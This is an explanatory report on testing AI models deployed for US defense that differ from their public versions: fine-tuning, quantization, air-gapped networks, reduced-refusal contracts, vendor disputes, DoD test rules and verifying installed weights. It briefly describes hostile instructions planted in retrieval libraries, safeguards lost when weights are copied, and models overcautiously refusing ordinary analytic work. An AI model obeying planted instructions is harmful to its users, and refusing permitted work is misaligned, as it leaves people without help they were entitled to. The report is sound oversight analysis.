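# Evaluating AI for Defense Use When the Deployed System Differs from the Public Model

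## How defense versions of AI models come to differ from public ones

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for work ranging from handling travel forms to sorting intelligence reports. Companies develop these models for the public and for businesses, then supply government customers with a variant. The variant may have extra training on military material, decline fewer requests, run on smaller computers, or sit on a network that the company cannot reach. The *public version* is the model as a company sells or releases it to ordinary customers. The *defense version* is the model and its surrounding software as they run for a military or intelligence user.

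Companies publish safety tests of the public version. A military buyer who relies on those tests assumes that the defense version behaves the same way, but differences can arise at several points in the system. Most public documents on the subject come from the United States, which has also gone furthest in putting commercial models on military networks.

### The parts of a deployed model

A language model generates responses using its *weights*, which are billions of numbers set during training. Software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and combines these lists with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition. This produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Training on examples and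 ratings of answers produces behaviors such as refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent. Because these behaviors are stored in the weights, nobody can confirm that a model still has them by reading the program's code.

Suppose an intelligence analyst asks an AI assistant about ship movements at a foreign port. The software around the model first puts a *system prompt* in front of the question. This prompt contains standing instructions on the assistant's role and limits, and users normally do not see it. If the assistant has *document retrieval*, a search program finds passages in a library that resemble the question and adds them to the same input, so a different library will produce different answers even when the model's weights are the same. If the assistant has *tools*, the model can output a request in a fixed format, such as a database query, which the software carries out before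 feeding the result back to the model. A mistake can then alter a file or send a message, as well as produce a wrong sentence.

*Filters*, which are often smaller models, check each question and answer and block anything in a forbidden category. Companies that serve the public over the internet also monitor accounts for patterns of misuse. *Safeguards* are everything that limits a model's outputs, including trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. A customer who copies the weights to another computer gets the trained refusals with them, but not the filters or monitoring, which are separate programs supported by staff. The copy runs without those two safeguards unless someone installs replacements.

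The last source of difference is the chips and software that run the model's weights. They limit how much text the model can take in at once and how fast it answers, and they often determine how many bits the operator can use to store each weight.

### What fine-tuning and quantization do

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on extra data to change what it knows or how it behaves. Engineers collect examples of the output they want, such as intelligence reports paired with good summaries. For each example the software measures how improbable the model rated the desired answer, and then shifts each weight a little in the direction that makes the answer more probable:

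new weight = old weight − η × (∂L / ∂weight)

Here L is the measured error and η is a small step size. After thousands of such steps, the model writes more like the examples. But L measures error only on the examples, so if none of them involves a dangerous request, nothing in the formula keeps the model's responses to such requests from changing. They can change because the same weights produce both summaries and refusals. Engineers can instead freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, which takes less computation, but the add-on still acts on every input.

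*Quantization* means storing the weights with fewer bits so that the model runs on smaller hardware. Going from sixteen bits to eight reduces the number of distinct values a weight can take from 65,536 to 256. In a simple eight-bit scheme, the software takes a block of weights, divides the largest absolute value by 127 to get a step size s, and stores each weight w as the whole number nearest to w/s. If the largest weight in the block is 0.635, the step is 0.005. A weight of 0.0123 is then stored as 2, which the software later converts back to 0.010. The rounding error is at most half a step, here 0.0025. A model with 70 billion weights shrinks from about 140 gigabytes to about 70, and may need half as many chips.

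Each error is tiny, but the errors pass through many layers and can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the rest of the answer may also differ. Testers have to measure whether that happens often enough to matter. Users will probably not notice either procedure, since the product name and the screen can stay the same.

### Network levels and air gaps

The US government sorts information by the harm its disclosure could do and runs separate networks for different levels. *Controlled unclassified information*, such as personnel files and procurement papers, is sensitive but not classified. Information is *secret* if its release could cause serious damage to national security, and *top secret* if the damage could be exceptionally grave. The Defense Department's main networks for these three levels are NIPRNet, SIPRNet and JWICS, respectively.

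Cloud services have their own scale, called Impact Levels. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes Impact Level 5 as the highest authorization for handling sensitive but unclassified data. Level 6 covers secret information, and top secret systems fall outside the scale.

An *air-gapped network* has no connection to the internet or to the vendor. Staff bring in data and software on physical media, after checks. The gap keeps remote attackers away from the model and keeps users' questions from leaking out. It also prevents the vendor from correcting faults, updating filters or noticing misuse, and it disables any tool that depends on the web. It does not protect against wrong answers, dishonest insiders, or an adversary's instructions hidden in a document that staff load into the library.

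A vendor can still have access to a model deployed on a classified network. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced a deployment in classified environments in which the company would run and update the filters itself, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. (The Defense Department has used the name Department of War since a 2025 executive order, but only Congress can change the name officially.) A buyer therefore cannot determine from the classification level alone who can change or observe the system.

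### Claude Gov

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, met the Pentagon's requirements for classified work in late 2024, according to Scientific American, and Claude was for some time the only large language model publicly known to operate in classified settings. In June 2025, Anthropic announced a set of models exclusively for agencies that work in classified environments (*Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, 2025). A person familiar with the product confirmed to Nextgov/FCW that the models could run at the top secret level (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*).

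Anthropic said the models were better at handling intelligence documents, certain languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data. It also said that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and had undergone the same rigorous safety testing as its other models. That last claim is about procedure, and the same tests can produce different results. If the models do decline fewer requests, some tests that count refusals should give different results. Anthropic did not give the scores, name the tests or explain how it had lowered refusals, which could have been through training, a new system prompt or looser filters.

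How people use the outputs is also hard to establish. An interviewee told Scientific American that Claude sits "on top" of existing software and has no connection to anything that could issue a weapon command. Yet The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Both accounts can be true, because a model with no link to a weapon can still supply text that people use to choose targets.

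### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the deployment with the most potential users, is an unclassified web portal for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened on December 9, 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the portal on February 9, 2026. ChatGPT Mil went live on August 31 after months of security testing, and the department announced the arrival of xAI's Grok the same day. Both are cleared for Impact Level 5, as Vincent reported.

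OpenAI wrote that the product has safeguards "at the model and platform level", and that data stays inside the government environment and is not used to train its commercial models. In Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, a defense official called the product "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model". This could mean that the same weights run on separate government computers, or that OpenAI trained different weights. The first reading seems more likely because the official was explaining why controlled information cannot go onto a commercial service, but neither the company nor the department confirms it in these announcements. A buyer would need to know, because published tests of the public weights are much more useful if the deployed weights are identical.

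Defense versions can also lack features that the public versions have. ChatGPT Mil started with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (chatbots that users configure for a task), with other features to follow. In September an official complained to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that GenAI.mil offered no way for other programs to call the models, no agents and no access to the user's inbox. The same official estimated getting as much done in 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous person's impression, and the complaint about agents cannot apply to everyone, since the department had been training sailors to build agents in July. Still, it illustrates how a strong model can be much less useful without the tools around it.

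OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov/FCW that they do not want models on GenAI.mil used for combat. The more consequential uses are on classified systems, where less information is public.

### Models on classified networks and the question of refusals

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026, and the Pentagon reached similar agreements with Google and xAI. OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud and not on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as those aboard drones. It also said it would keep control of its safeguards and would not supply "guardrails off" models. OpenAI claimed that other AI labs had reduced or removed their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies, but it offered no evidence. Anthropic's statement that Claude Gov refuses less is consistent with that claim, though Anthropic presented the change as better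 handling of documents, not as the removal of a protection.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, that lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables and defines them as models for national security use with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson also said that the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. However, The Intercept had requested only executed documents, none of the released documents was marked as a draft, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version before retracting the confirmation. The February 27 contract has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government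 blacked out all the text beneath it. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, but weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply one.

The practical meaning of "minimal refusal rates" is also unclear. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably refers to "little or no safeguards". It could also mean only that the model should make fewer mistaken refusals. For example, a model that declines to summarize a report on a car bombing because the subject is violent is of no use to an analyst, and a developer could correct that while leaving other limits in place. A refusal rate includes both mistaken and intended refusals, so a low figure does not show which kind the developer removed. The document does not specify which requests the department had in mind.

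### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

The change of vendors on classified networks began with a disagreement over contract terms. In July 2025 the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to the account of the court record in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on February 26.

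The department held that defense software must be available for every lawful purpose, without further conditions from the supplier. Anthropic wanted the two exclusions in writing. OpenAI, which has publicly opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording and argued that its control over the deployment protects much the same limits. The Intercept objects that the deal permits any use the government considers legal. The main question is whether a limit is safer in a contract or in software the vendor operates, which depends partly on whether the vendor can still access that software.

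In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic's products a supply chain risk, and the department's chief information officer ordered their removal within 180 days. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the transition. Claude was by then part of other companies' products, including Maven Smart System, a platform from the software firm Palantir that the military uses to analyze intelligence data. On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors, and that the Maven work had moved months before. In early October, about a month after the 180-day deadline, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in the Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre, confirmed that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

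Michael told Vincent and other reporters that depending on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of one's view of the dispute. He also said that Maven users preferred the newer ChatGPT versions to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was defending his own department's decision and gave no test figures.

Anthropic challenged the department's designation in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two laws. Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) follows a July hearing in the California case, where the issue was whether the department had used the designation to punish protected speech. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic in that case in late August. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., which had the case under the other law, upheld the department's action by two votes to one on September 25. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case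 on October 13, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which that court reversed rulings for the executive. As of late November, the designation at issue in Washington remained in force.

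For evaluators, replacing the model matters more than the lawsuit. A contractual ban binds the customer but does not change the model's outputs. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT or Grok changes both the weights and the trained refusals, even if the analysts' screens look the same, so evaluators cannot assume that test results for the old model apply to the new one.

### The buyer's problem

When developers release a major public model, they usually publish a long test report, often called a "system card". It includes scores on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It also includes the findings of *red teams*, testers who try to make a system fail or misbehave. Very little comparable information is public for defense versions. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov devotes part of one sentence to safety testing, and OpenAI's announcement for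 GenAI.mil has a general line about safeguards.

Some information is withheld for security, because a list of a military system's weaknesses would help an adversary, and some for commercial confidentiality. The government cited both reasons when it censored descriptions of new deliverables in the contracts that The Intercept obtained. The department probably knows more than it publishes, because all four 2025 contracts provide for company briefings on model performance and for risk-forecasting exercises. Khlaaf told The Intercept that such self-reporting is a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better. The contracts also let the department share its own benchmark datasets with the companies. This may help them build more useful models, but a benchmark is a much weaker check once the developer has seen the questions.

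Suppose an intelligence agency wants an assistant for its analysts. Its contractor takes a public model with a full published test report, fine-tunes it on classified reports and compresses the weights from 16-bit to 8-bit. The contractor also makes the model refuse less, replaces the vendor's filters with government ones, links the assistant to a classified document library and installs it on an air-gapped network. The vendor reported that the public version complied with 2 percent of harmful requests in a red-team exercise, but it tested the 16-bit weights before the extra training, with its own filters running and no classified library attached. The agency's assistant might comply with 1 percent of the same requests or with 20, and officials can't tell which from the published report.

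## What defense testing rules require

Defense Department rules already require programs to test what they buy, so the agency in this example would not have to invent its own tests. The rules distinguish two kinds of testing. *Developmental testing* takes place under controlled conditions during development, to find faults and check that the system meets its specifications. *Operational testing* examines the whole system with typical users under realistic conditions. For the analysts' assistant, a developmental test might count how many ship names the model leaves out of its summaries. In an operational test, analysts would work a normal shift with the assistant on the classified network, and testers would check the analysts' reports.

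### Binding rules and guidance

Three binding Department of Defense documents took effect on December 9, 2024. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general rules for operational testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) prescribes the test plan. They apply throughout the department, which includes the Defense Intelligence Agency but not the CIA.

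The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives government test teams advice that program managers are not required to follow.

All four texts were still in effect in mid-2026. In July, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* listed both manuals with their original dates and no amendments. In June, the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the department's acquisition university, had no later entry for the instruction or the guidebook. The main addition was the department's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), which covers developmental testing against cyberattack. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, officials planned as of March 2026 to revise the testing policies by the end of the year. A contract signed in 2027 may therefore fall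 under different rules.

The manuals assign guidance on AI testing to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which became the Super Intelligence Office after a September 2026 executive order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) notes that the order does not alter existing AI regulations.

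### Who plans, runs and approves the tests

At the start of a program, its manager must set up a test team that includes testers, future users, intelligence staff and AI specialists. The team writes a test plan that lists the decisions officials will have to make, the evidence needed for each decision, and the tests that will supply it. The team updates the plan at each major decision and after major program changes, such as a capability update.

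A government operational test agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, runs the operational tests. It must use trained operators and a system that is representative of the one that will go into service. The contractor's employees may take part only in roles they will have in real operations. OpenAI staff who run the filters in a classified deployment could therefore run them during a test, but a contractor that fine-tunes the analysts' assistant and then hands it over could not help the analysts use it during the test.

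Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 as an independent check on this work. The director keeps a list of programs to oversee, approves their test plans, analyzes the data separately and reports to the defense secretary and to Congress. A program can be listed because of its cost, strong interest from Congress or the department, or the critical warfighting capability it provides. A "militarily significant change" to an existing system also qualifies. An AI assistant for analysts would probably cost too little to be listed for that reason, but it could qualify if commanders came to depend on it.

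For programs not on the list, the official who makes the program's main purchasing decisions approves the plan. This official may want the system in service quickly, so the approval is less independent. In both cases, the final plan is due 30 days before the decision it supports, unless the parties agree on another date, and operational testing cannot start until the plan is approved.

### The gap for generative AI

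Manual 5000.101 concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, such as photographs labeled "tank" or "truck". It does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI", though the department intends to extend it when test procedures for those types mature. Large language models are generative AI, so the most detailed binding rules on AI testing do not cover the systems the department is now installing fastest.

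The exclusion removes the special procedures but not the duty to test, because Instruction 5000.98 and Manual 5000.100 contain no such exclusion. Manual 5000.101 still requires test plans to account for hallucinations, which are mainly a fault of generative models. Instruction 5000.98 directs testers of AI systems to a "DoDM 5000.97", which is not on the official list of manuals and is presumably a mistake for 5000.101.

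The guidebook leaves generative AI to future releases as well, and describes testing it as "still in its infancy". People use these models for tasks that nobody trained them to do, so testers have to measure how well a model does its intended task and also find out which other tasks it can do reliably. The field also moves faster than the guidance. The guidebook, published in February 2025, lists the largest Llama model at 70 billion weights, but Meta had released one with 405 billion the previous July.

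The guidebook's general advice on machine learning is still useful for language models. Testers of physical equipment often measure performance under a chosen set of conditions and estimate what happens in between. If an aircraft performs well at 5,000 and 10,000 feet, it will probably perform well at 7,500. This method works when performance changes smoothly. But a small change in a model's input can cause a large change in its output, and the method then makes the model look more predictable than it is. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, using red teams and automated searches to look for the worst cases. It also warns that evaluators cannot easily generalize from particular tests, which is a reason for caution with a vendor's published scores.

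### Changed and retrained models

The Department of Defense's AI manual is not binding for the analysts' assistant, but its provisions on modified models fit the assistant closely. Under the manual, evaluators must consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for use on different platforms. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit weights is one such compression. Test plans must specify when, how and how often developers retrain the model, and which tests follow. These include regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether a change has broken something. Testers must also track versions of the data and the model, and relate changes in performance to earlier results.

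The manual notes that several training runs on the same data can produce different models. So if the contractor repeats the fine-tuning on identical reports, the agency cannot assume that the first model's test results hold for the second.

The rules also cover test data. Developers train the model on one dataset and adjust its settings with another. They share a third with the testers so that both sides measure the model in the same way. The fourth is an independent test set, which shares no items with the others and is never given to the developers. For the assistant, the agency would have to set aside some classified reports before fine-tuning began. Keeping the test set separate from the public version's training data is harder, because vendors seldom disclose what they trained on.

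Several broader provisions are binding. Under the Department of Defense's general instruction, testers who reuse data from earlier tests need a procedure for reviewing data that later hardware or software changes may have affected. The program manager and the testers must also agree on measurable criteria for when a new evaluation is needed, such as the passage of time or a change of mission. A *re-test trigger* is an event of this kind, agreed in advance, that invalidates earlier test evidence. The instruction provides for follow-on operational testing after modifications, loss of performance, new missions or new threats, and calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of AI systems. It does not specify how large a change must be to require new testing, so two programs could treat the same update differently.

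These rules mainly cover comparisons between a system and its own earlier versions within a government program, but the vendor tested the assistant's public version before the program existed. The closest provision is in the rapid fielding section of Manual 5000.100, which requires the plan to specify the additional testing needed "to address differences between the tested prototype and the planned production configuration". An agency could apply this rule to the assistant by treating the public version as the prototype, although the vendor, not the government, ran the earlier tests.

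### Commercial products and contractor data

Commercial software is not exempt from testing. Under the Department of Defense's manual on test plans, a program must state in its plan whether its software is off-the-shelf or newly developed. The test team then assesses how much independent testing the software needs and how much earlier data the team can use. The factors include the system's complexity, the quality of the contractor's testing, how closely the test conditions resembled operations, how much the government knows about the development process, and how serious a failure would be. A vendor's system card might show good testing, but the test conditions would bear little resemblance to operations because the vendor tested a public service without classified documents or military users.

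The program can get better evidence through the contract. The same manual requires terms that let testers see the contractor's test plans before testing begins, observe the tests, and get the data and reports afterwards. The terms must also give testers access to facilities and development networks. For AI, they must cover the training data "documented in data cards" and the results of evaluations. A data card is a short document describing a dataset's origin and how developers processed it. The wording doesn't make clear whether testers get the data or only the card.

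Manual 5000.101 goes further by including the model's architecture, trained parameters (the weights) and training methods in its list of items for the contract. But the manual excludes generative AI, so an agency buying a language model has a much weaker basis for demanding the weights than for demanding documentation and evaluation results, which a binding rule covers. These rules also direct only what the government negotiates for. A company whose business depends on secret weights can refuse, and officials then have to decide whether to buy the product anyway.

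### Purchases that get less testing

The amount of operational testing depends partly on the purchasing route, which the department calls an acquisition pathway. Instruction 5000.98 sets different requirements for each pathway. The table covers the pathways most relevant to AI software.

| Route | Purpose | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent capability | Meeting an urgent need in under two years | An assessment before deployment, with more after it |
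| Middle tier | Rapid prototyping or rapid fielding | An operational demonstration, run as a full initial test if the system goes directly into long-term use |
| Software | A first usable version within a year of funding, then updates at least annually | An assessment or a full initial test, depending on how critical the mission is |
| Business systems | Administration, such as finance or personnel | An assessment before limited deployment and a full initial test before full deployment |
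| Services | Buying a service instead of a product | Required only if the service affects warfighting capability, with a focus on cyberattack and compatibility with other systems |

A full initial test uses dedicated field trials with trained operators and covers all the connected systems users need. An assessment can be smaller and can use a version not yet ready for service. For the software route, the instruction is inconsistent about whether an assessment can replace the initial test. One passage prohibits this, and another lets test agencies choose between the two for each release. Test agencies are also supposed to follow the developers' testing throughout, but only "as resources allow".

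A subscription to a model that runs on a vendor's servers could count as a service. If officials judge that it does not affect warfighting, the instruction requires no operational test. This is reasonable for a tool that fills in travel forms, but less so for a chatbot that the same staff later use to summarize intelligence, because a new use under the same purchase does not prompt a new decision.

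Prototype agreements, which the department calls "other transactions", are exempt from many ordinary contracting rules. The 2025 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were of this type. Testing rules depend on the pathway, not the type of contract, so a prototype inside a formal program still needs a test plan. An experiment outside any program may never reach the purchasing decisions that trigger operational testing, even if many people use it. Follow-on testing generally does not apply to the middle tier, so a model modified after an operational demonstration could stay in use without another operational test until the program moved to a different pathway.

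### Fewer testers

The director's office has shrunk sharply. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office had 126 authorized civilian posts but only 82 civilians and 12 military members in place. The order allowed 30 civilians, 15 military members and one senior leader, which cut authorized civilian posts by 76 percent and actual staff by about half. Press reports give different figures for the cut because they use different baselines. The office also lost its contractor support within seven days. Staffing has since partially recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

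The office also shortened its oversight list, which had 173 programs in May 2025. It removed 90 of them after the order, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). That figure overstates the loss of oversight because some of the programs had been canceled or merged, but the office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. GAO found that the staff cuts included action officers, who assess individual programs, and concluded that continued shortages would make effective oversight difficult.

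Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that by August 2026 the office had taken its public reports off its website. The department called this a security measure. According to the watchdog group POGO, the annual reports and oversight lists were still on the site on August 17, but no pages linked to them. POGO posted the links itself. Without a current public list, outsiders cannot easily find out whether the director oversees a given AI program.

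*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports, from another GAO audit, that the department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. The division's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because, officials said, staff were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. The department is therefore short of the people who would have to fill the gap in the manuals.

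### The 30-day target and the argument over speed

Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a January 2026 memorandum, set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for choosing vendors. It treated testing and certification as possible barriers to remove, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could in principle waive much of the instruction and the manuals, but not the laws that some of their provisions implement.

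Congress has moved more slowly. Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to form an AI model assessment team by June 2026 and to produce a department-wide assessment framework by June 2027, about 17 months after the department adopted its 30-day target.

The department argues for speed partly as a way to reduce waste. Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant functions in the test office that "do not support operational agility or resource efficiency", according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. A better argument is that models become outdated quickly. If approval takes a year, users get an older model than the public has, perhaps with known faults that the newer version corrects. Staff may also be tempted to use the version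 they have at home for work if the official tool is much worse. ChatGPT Mil launched more than six months after it was announced, which is longer than the interval between some model releases.

Critics reply that the cuts remove the people who find faults before soldiers encounter them. In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the reorganization "costly and reckless" and said the department had offered no analysis to justify it (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limits, and that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI.

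The 30-day target is also hard to meet under the rules on test plans. If a new model is a major enough change to require an updated plan, that plan is due 30 days before the decision to field the model. To meet the target, the program would have to submit the plan on the day the model is released. It could agree on a shorter deadline with whoever approves the plan, or write the plan in advance, with a fixed set of tests for every new version. The second option seems better because it also stops officials from choosing the tests after seeing how the model performs.

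Moving quickly does not always mean testing less. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers in purchasing strategy from the start, testing in repeated cycles and getting continuous user feedback. The department agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five and rejected one. The case for speed is strongest for an unclassified tool that the vendor can correct within hours, and much weaker for the analysts' assistant, which differs from the public version in six ways and runs on a network the vendor cannot reach.

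### British and NATO practice

The UK Ministry of Defence issued a directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It emphasizes the responsibilities of named people more than test events. Defense organizations must appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and project teams must manage risks throughout a system's life. A modified model should therefore stay within one continuing process, with the same officials responsible before and after the change. In the United States, whether a modification leads to another operational test depends partly on how the system is bought. The British approach leaves fewer formal gaps, but it relies more on officials' judgment and on their having enough technical staff.

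NATO leaves most testing to its members. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, it set a goal of creating an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI from existing test centers, but the public summary has no re-testing rule for modified models. NATO also buys systems for its own headquarters. In 2025 it acquired a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which includes language models, about six months after defining what it needed. An ally that received a copy of the analysts' assistant with its own document library would have to decide under national rules how much of the American testing to repeat.

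## Recording what was changed and confirming which model is installed

Before the agency can plan tests for the analysts' assistant, it has to know how the assistant differs from the model the vendor tested. A *change record* is a list of every difference between the public and defense versions, with the evidence for each entry. The agency will probably have to compile it, because no single party has all the information. The vendor knows how it trained the public version, the contractor knows what it did afterwards, and the agency's own staff run the network.

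The closest thing to a standard form is a software bill of materials, which is an ingredient list for a program. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, covers software in general. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a version for AI systems in May. It has fields for the model's version and producers, the earlier model it came from, the training methods, the datasets, the filters and the supporting software. The list is voluntary, and it has no named field for precision, refusal policy or system prompt. An agency that used it without adding these fields could overlook both the compression of the assistant and its lower refusal rate.

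A G7 rule worth copying is to enter "unknown", instead of leaving the field blank, when the person filling in the form cannot get a version number or check the model file. A blank in a change record could mean either that nothing changed or that nobody asked.

### What to ask for at each layer

The record starts with the base model, the exact public release that the contractor modified. The agency should ask the vendor for the version identifier and date of both the base model and the model in the published test report. A product name is not enough, because companies update models without renaming them. If the vendor cannot supply both dates, the agency has no basis for saying that the published results describe even the model the contractor started from.

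If the contractor fine-tuned the model, it should give the agency a data card for each dataset and a training log. The log should include the number of examples, the order of the steps, the settings, and whether the contractor changed all the weights or trained an add-on. Without the log, the agency should treat the result as a new model.

To record the model's numerical precision, the agency needs the compression tool's settings, including any parts of the model that the contractor left at 16 bits. It can roughly check the reported precision by dividing the file size by the number of weights, where one byte per weight means 8-bit precision. If the contractor doesn't provide the settings, it is safer to assume the model was compressed.

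The refusal policy should be a written list of request types, giving the intended response to each and the method that produces it, such as training, a system prompt or a filter. The contractor should also supply separate refusal counts for harmful and harmless requests, from before and after the change. A single overall rate would be as ambiguous as the Pentagon's phrase "minimal refusal rates". Without separate counts, the agency has to assume that the change removed some intended refusals along with the mistaken ones.

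The contractor has little reason to withhold a system prompt that it wrote for this customer, so the agency should insist on the full text. The vendor may be less willing to release the prompt it used in its own tests, and without that prompt the agency cannot reproduce those tests exactly.

The record should include a configuration file that lists each filter's version, the categories it blocks and the score at which it blocks them. The record should also identify who receives the alerts and what has replaced the vendor's account monitoring. An agency that gets no answer about filters should assume there are none, because filters do not come with the weights.

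For document retrieval, the contractor should supply a dated index of the library, the search settings and a list of the people who can add documents. Without these, testers cannot tell whether a wrong answer came from the model or an outdated report, or who could plant a document containing hostile instructions.

The list of tools should state what each tool is permitted to do, such as read a database or send a message, and whether a person has to approve the action. Administrators can compare the list with the permissions of the account the assistant runs under. If there is no list, testers should assume that the model can do anything the account can.

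The last layer is the serving software, which loads the weights and calculates the answers. The contractor should identify the program, its version, the hardware, the maximum input length and the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. These details can change the answers even when the weights are the same. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of the same two models. The answers never matched exactly, even with the random choice of tokens turned off. An agency that does not know the serving software can easily mistake such a difference for a change in the weights.

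### Checking the files

A complete record is of little use if it describes a different model from the one installed. An agency that holds the weights can check that the two match by using a *cryptographic hash*, a short number calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit number for a file of any size, and changing a single weight produces a completely different number. Testers calculate the hash of the files they test, and network staff repeat the calculation on the installed copy. If the numbers match, the files are the same. The G7 group recommends a hash method approved by an authority such as the US standards agency NIST.

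A hash is only as trustworthy as its source, since someone who replaces the weights could also replace the hash stored with them. A digital signature addresses this by combining the hash with the producer's secret key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check that the producer signed that exact hash. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has published a standard format for signing models. Its software works with any type of model file and accepts ordinary key pairs. These suit an air-gapped network because staff can bring in the public key once and then check signatures without contacting an outside service. Mihai Maruseac, a Google engineer quoted by OpenSSF, advises developers to sign a model when they train it and users to verify it every time they use it.

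A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the model is safe, or that the signer described it correctly. Google (2023) acknowledged that signing "cannot answer every question" about a model and proposed adding SLSA, a specification for describing how software was built. The result is a *signed build*, which has a signed list of the inputs, steps and resulting files.

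The analysts' assistant needs such a list because the contractor changes the weights, so their hash cannot match the public version's. The agency needs hashes of the public weights, the training data, the fine-tuned 16-bit weights and the final 8-bit weights. It can verify the compression to 8 bits by rerunning the tool with the same settings, which should normally produce an identical file. Repeating the fine-tuning might not produce the same weights, so the agency has to rely on the contractor's signed log or send someone to watch that step.

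The system prompt, filter settings and permissions need their own hashes, because changing them doesn't change the hash of the weights. The document library may change every day, so a dated index is more practical than a hash.

Even if the file on disk is correct, the server may have loaded a different one. Some recent chips have a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that can measure the software and weights it loads and sign the result. Cai and colleagues ran a small model on one chip with and without this protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced total output by about 3 percent and increased the wait for the first token by 16 percent, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. This slowdown seems acceptable, but the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the vendor has to supply hashes for comparison.

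### Comparing outputs when the files are out of reach

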